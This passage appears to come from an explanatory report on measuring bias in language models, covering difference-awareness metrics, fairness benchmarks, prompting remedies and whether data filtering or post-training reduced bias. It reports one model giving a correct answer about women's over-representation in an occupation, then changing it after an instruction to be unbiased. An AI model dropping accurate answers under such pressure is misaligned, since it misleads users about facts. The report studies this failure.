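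The study used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions with a real difference that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model invented a difference. For example, a model that correctly identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and invents 200 in another 1,000 questions where none exists has a difference awareness of 0.6 and a contextual awareness of 600/800 = 0.75.

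GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models invented fewer differences between groups but were no better at recognizing real ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually reduced difference awareness. One model gave the correct answer that women were over-represented in an occupation, then changed it after such an instruction.

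Half the benchmarks concern facts, so failing them is an error regardless of one's values. The other half concern disputed questions, such as who may wear a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind the answers counted as correct on these benchmarks, so a low score on them may reflect only a disagreement about values.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models can often recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Its remedy is a prompt that makes the model identify any relevant differences before deciding. The prompt improved results across ten models, which suggests that breaking the problem into steps works better than simply asking for fairness.

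### What the improvements can be traced to

Repairs to the training data have the least evidence behind them. Hofmann and colleagues argue that filters keep much of the web's overt racism out of language models but miss hidden prejudice. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the filters. Filters can also remove a group's own writing, as the filter for Google's C4 dataset did with African American English. For models trained on captioned pictures, balancing the data had a modest effect on links between gender and occupation.

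Training after pretraining is the most likely reason that models stopped insulting groups by name and began to favour minority names on résumés, since web text containing the usual prejudices would not easily produce that preference by itself. But this later training can also add bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research which found that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during this training, often favoured standard English over African American English.

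Outsiders can't separate these causes with confidence, because a company may change its data, its training and its hidden instructions between versions. For closed models, they usually can't see which pages a filter removed or which answers the human raters preferred. The summaries that California's AB 2013 requires need not reveal either. A developer could run the same dialect and résumé tests on a model straight after pretraining, after later training, and with and without its hidden instructions. Publishing the gap at each stage would show which step had reduced the bias, and the developer wouldn't have to release the training data.
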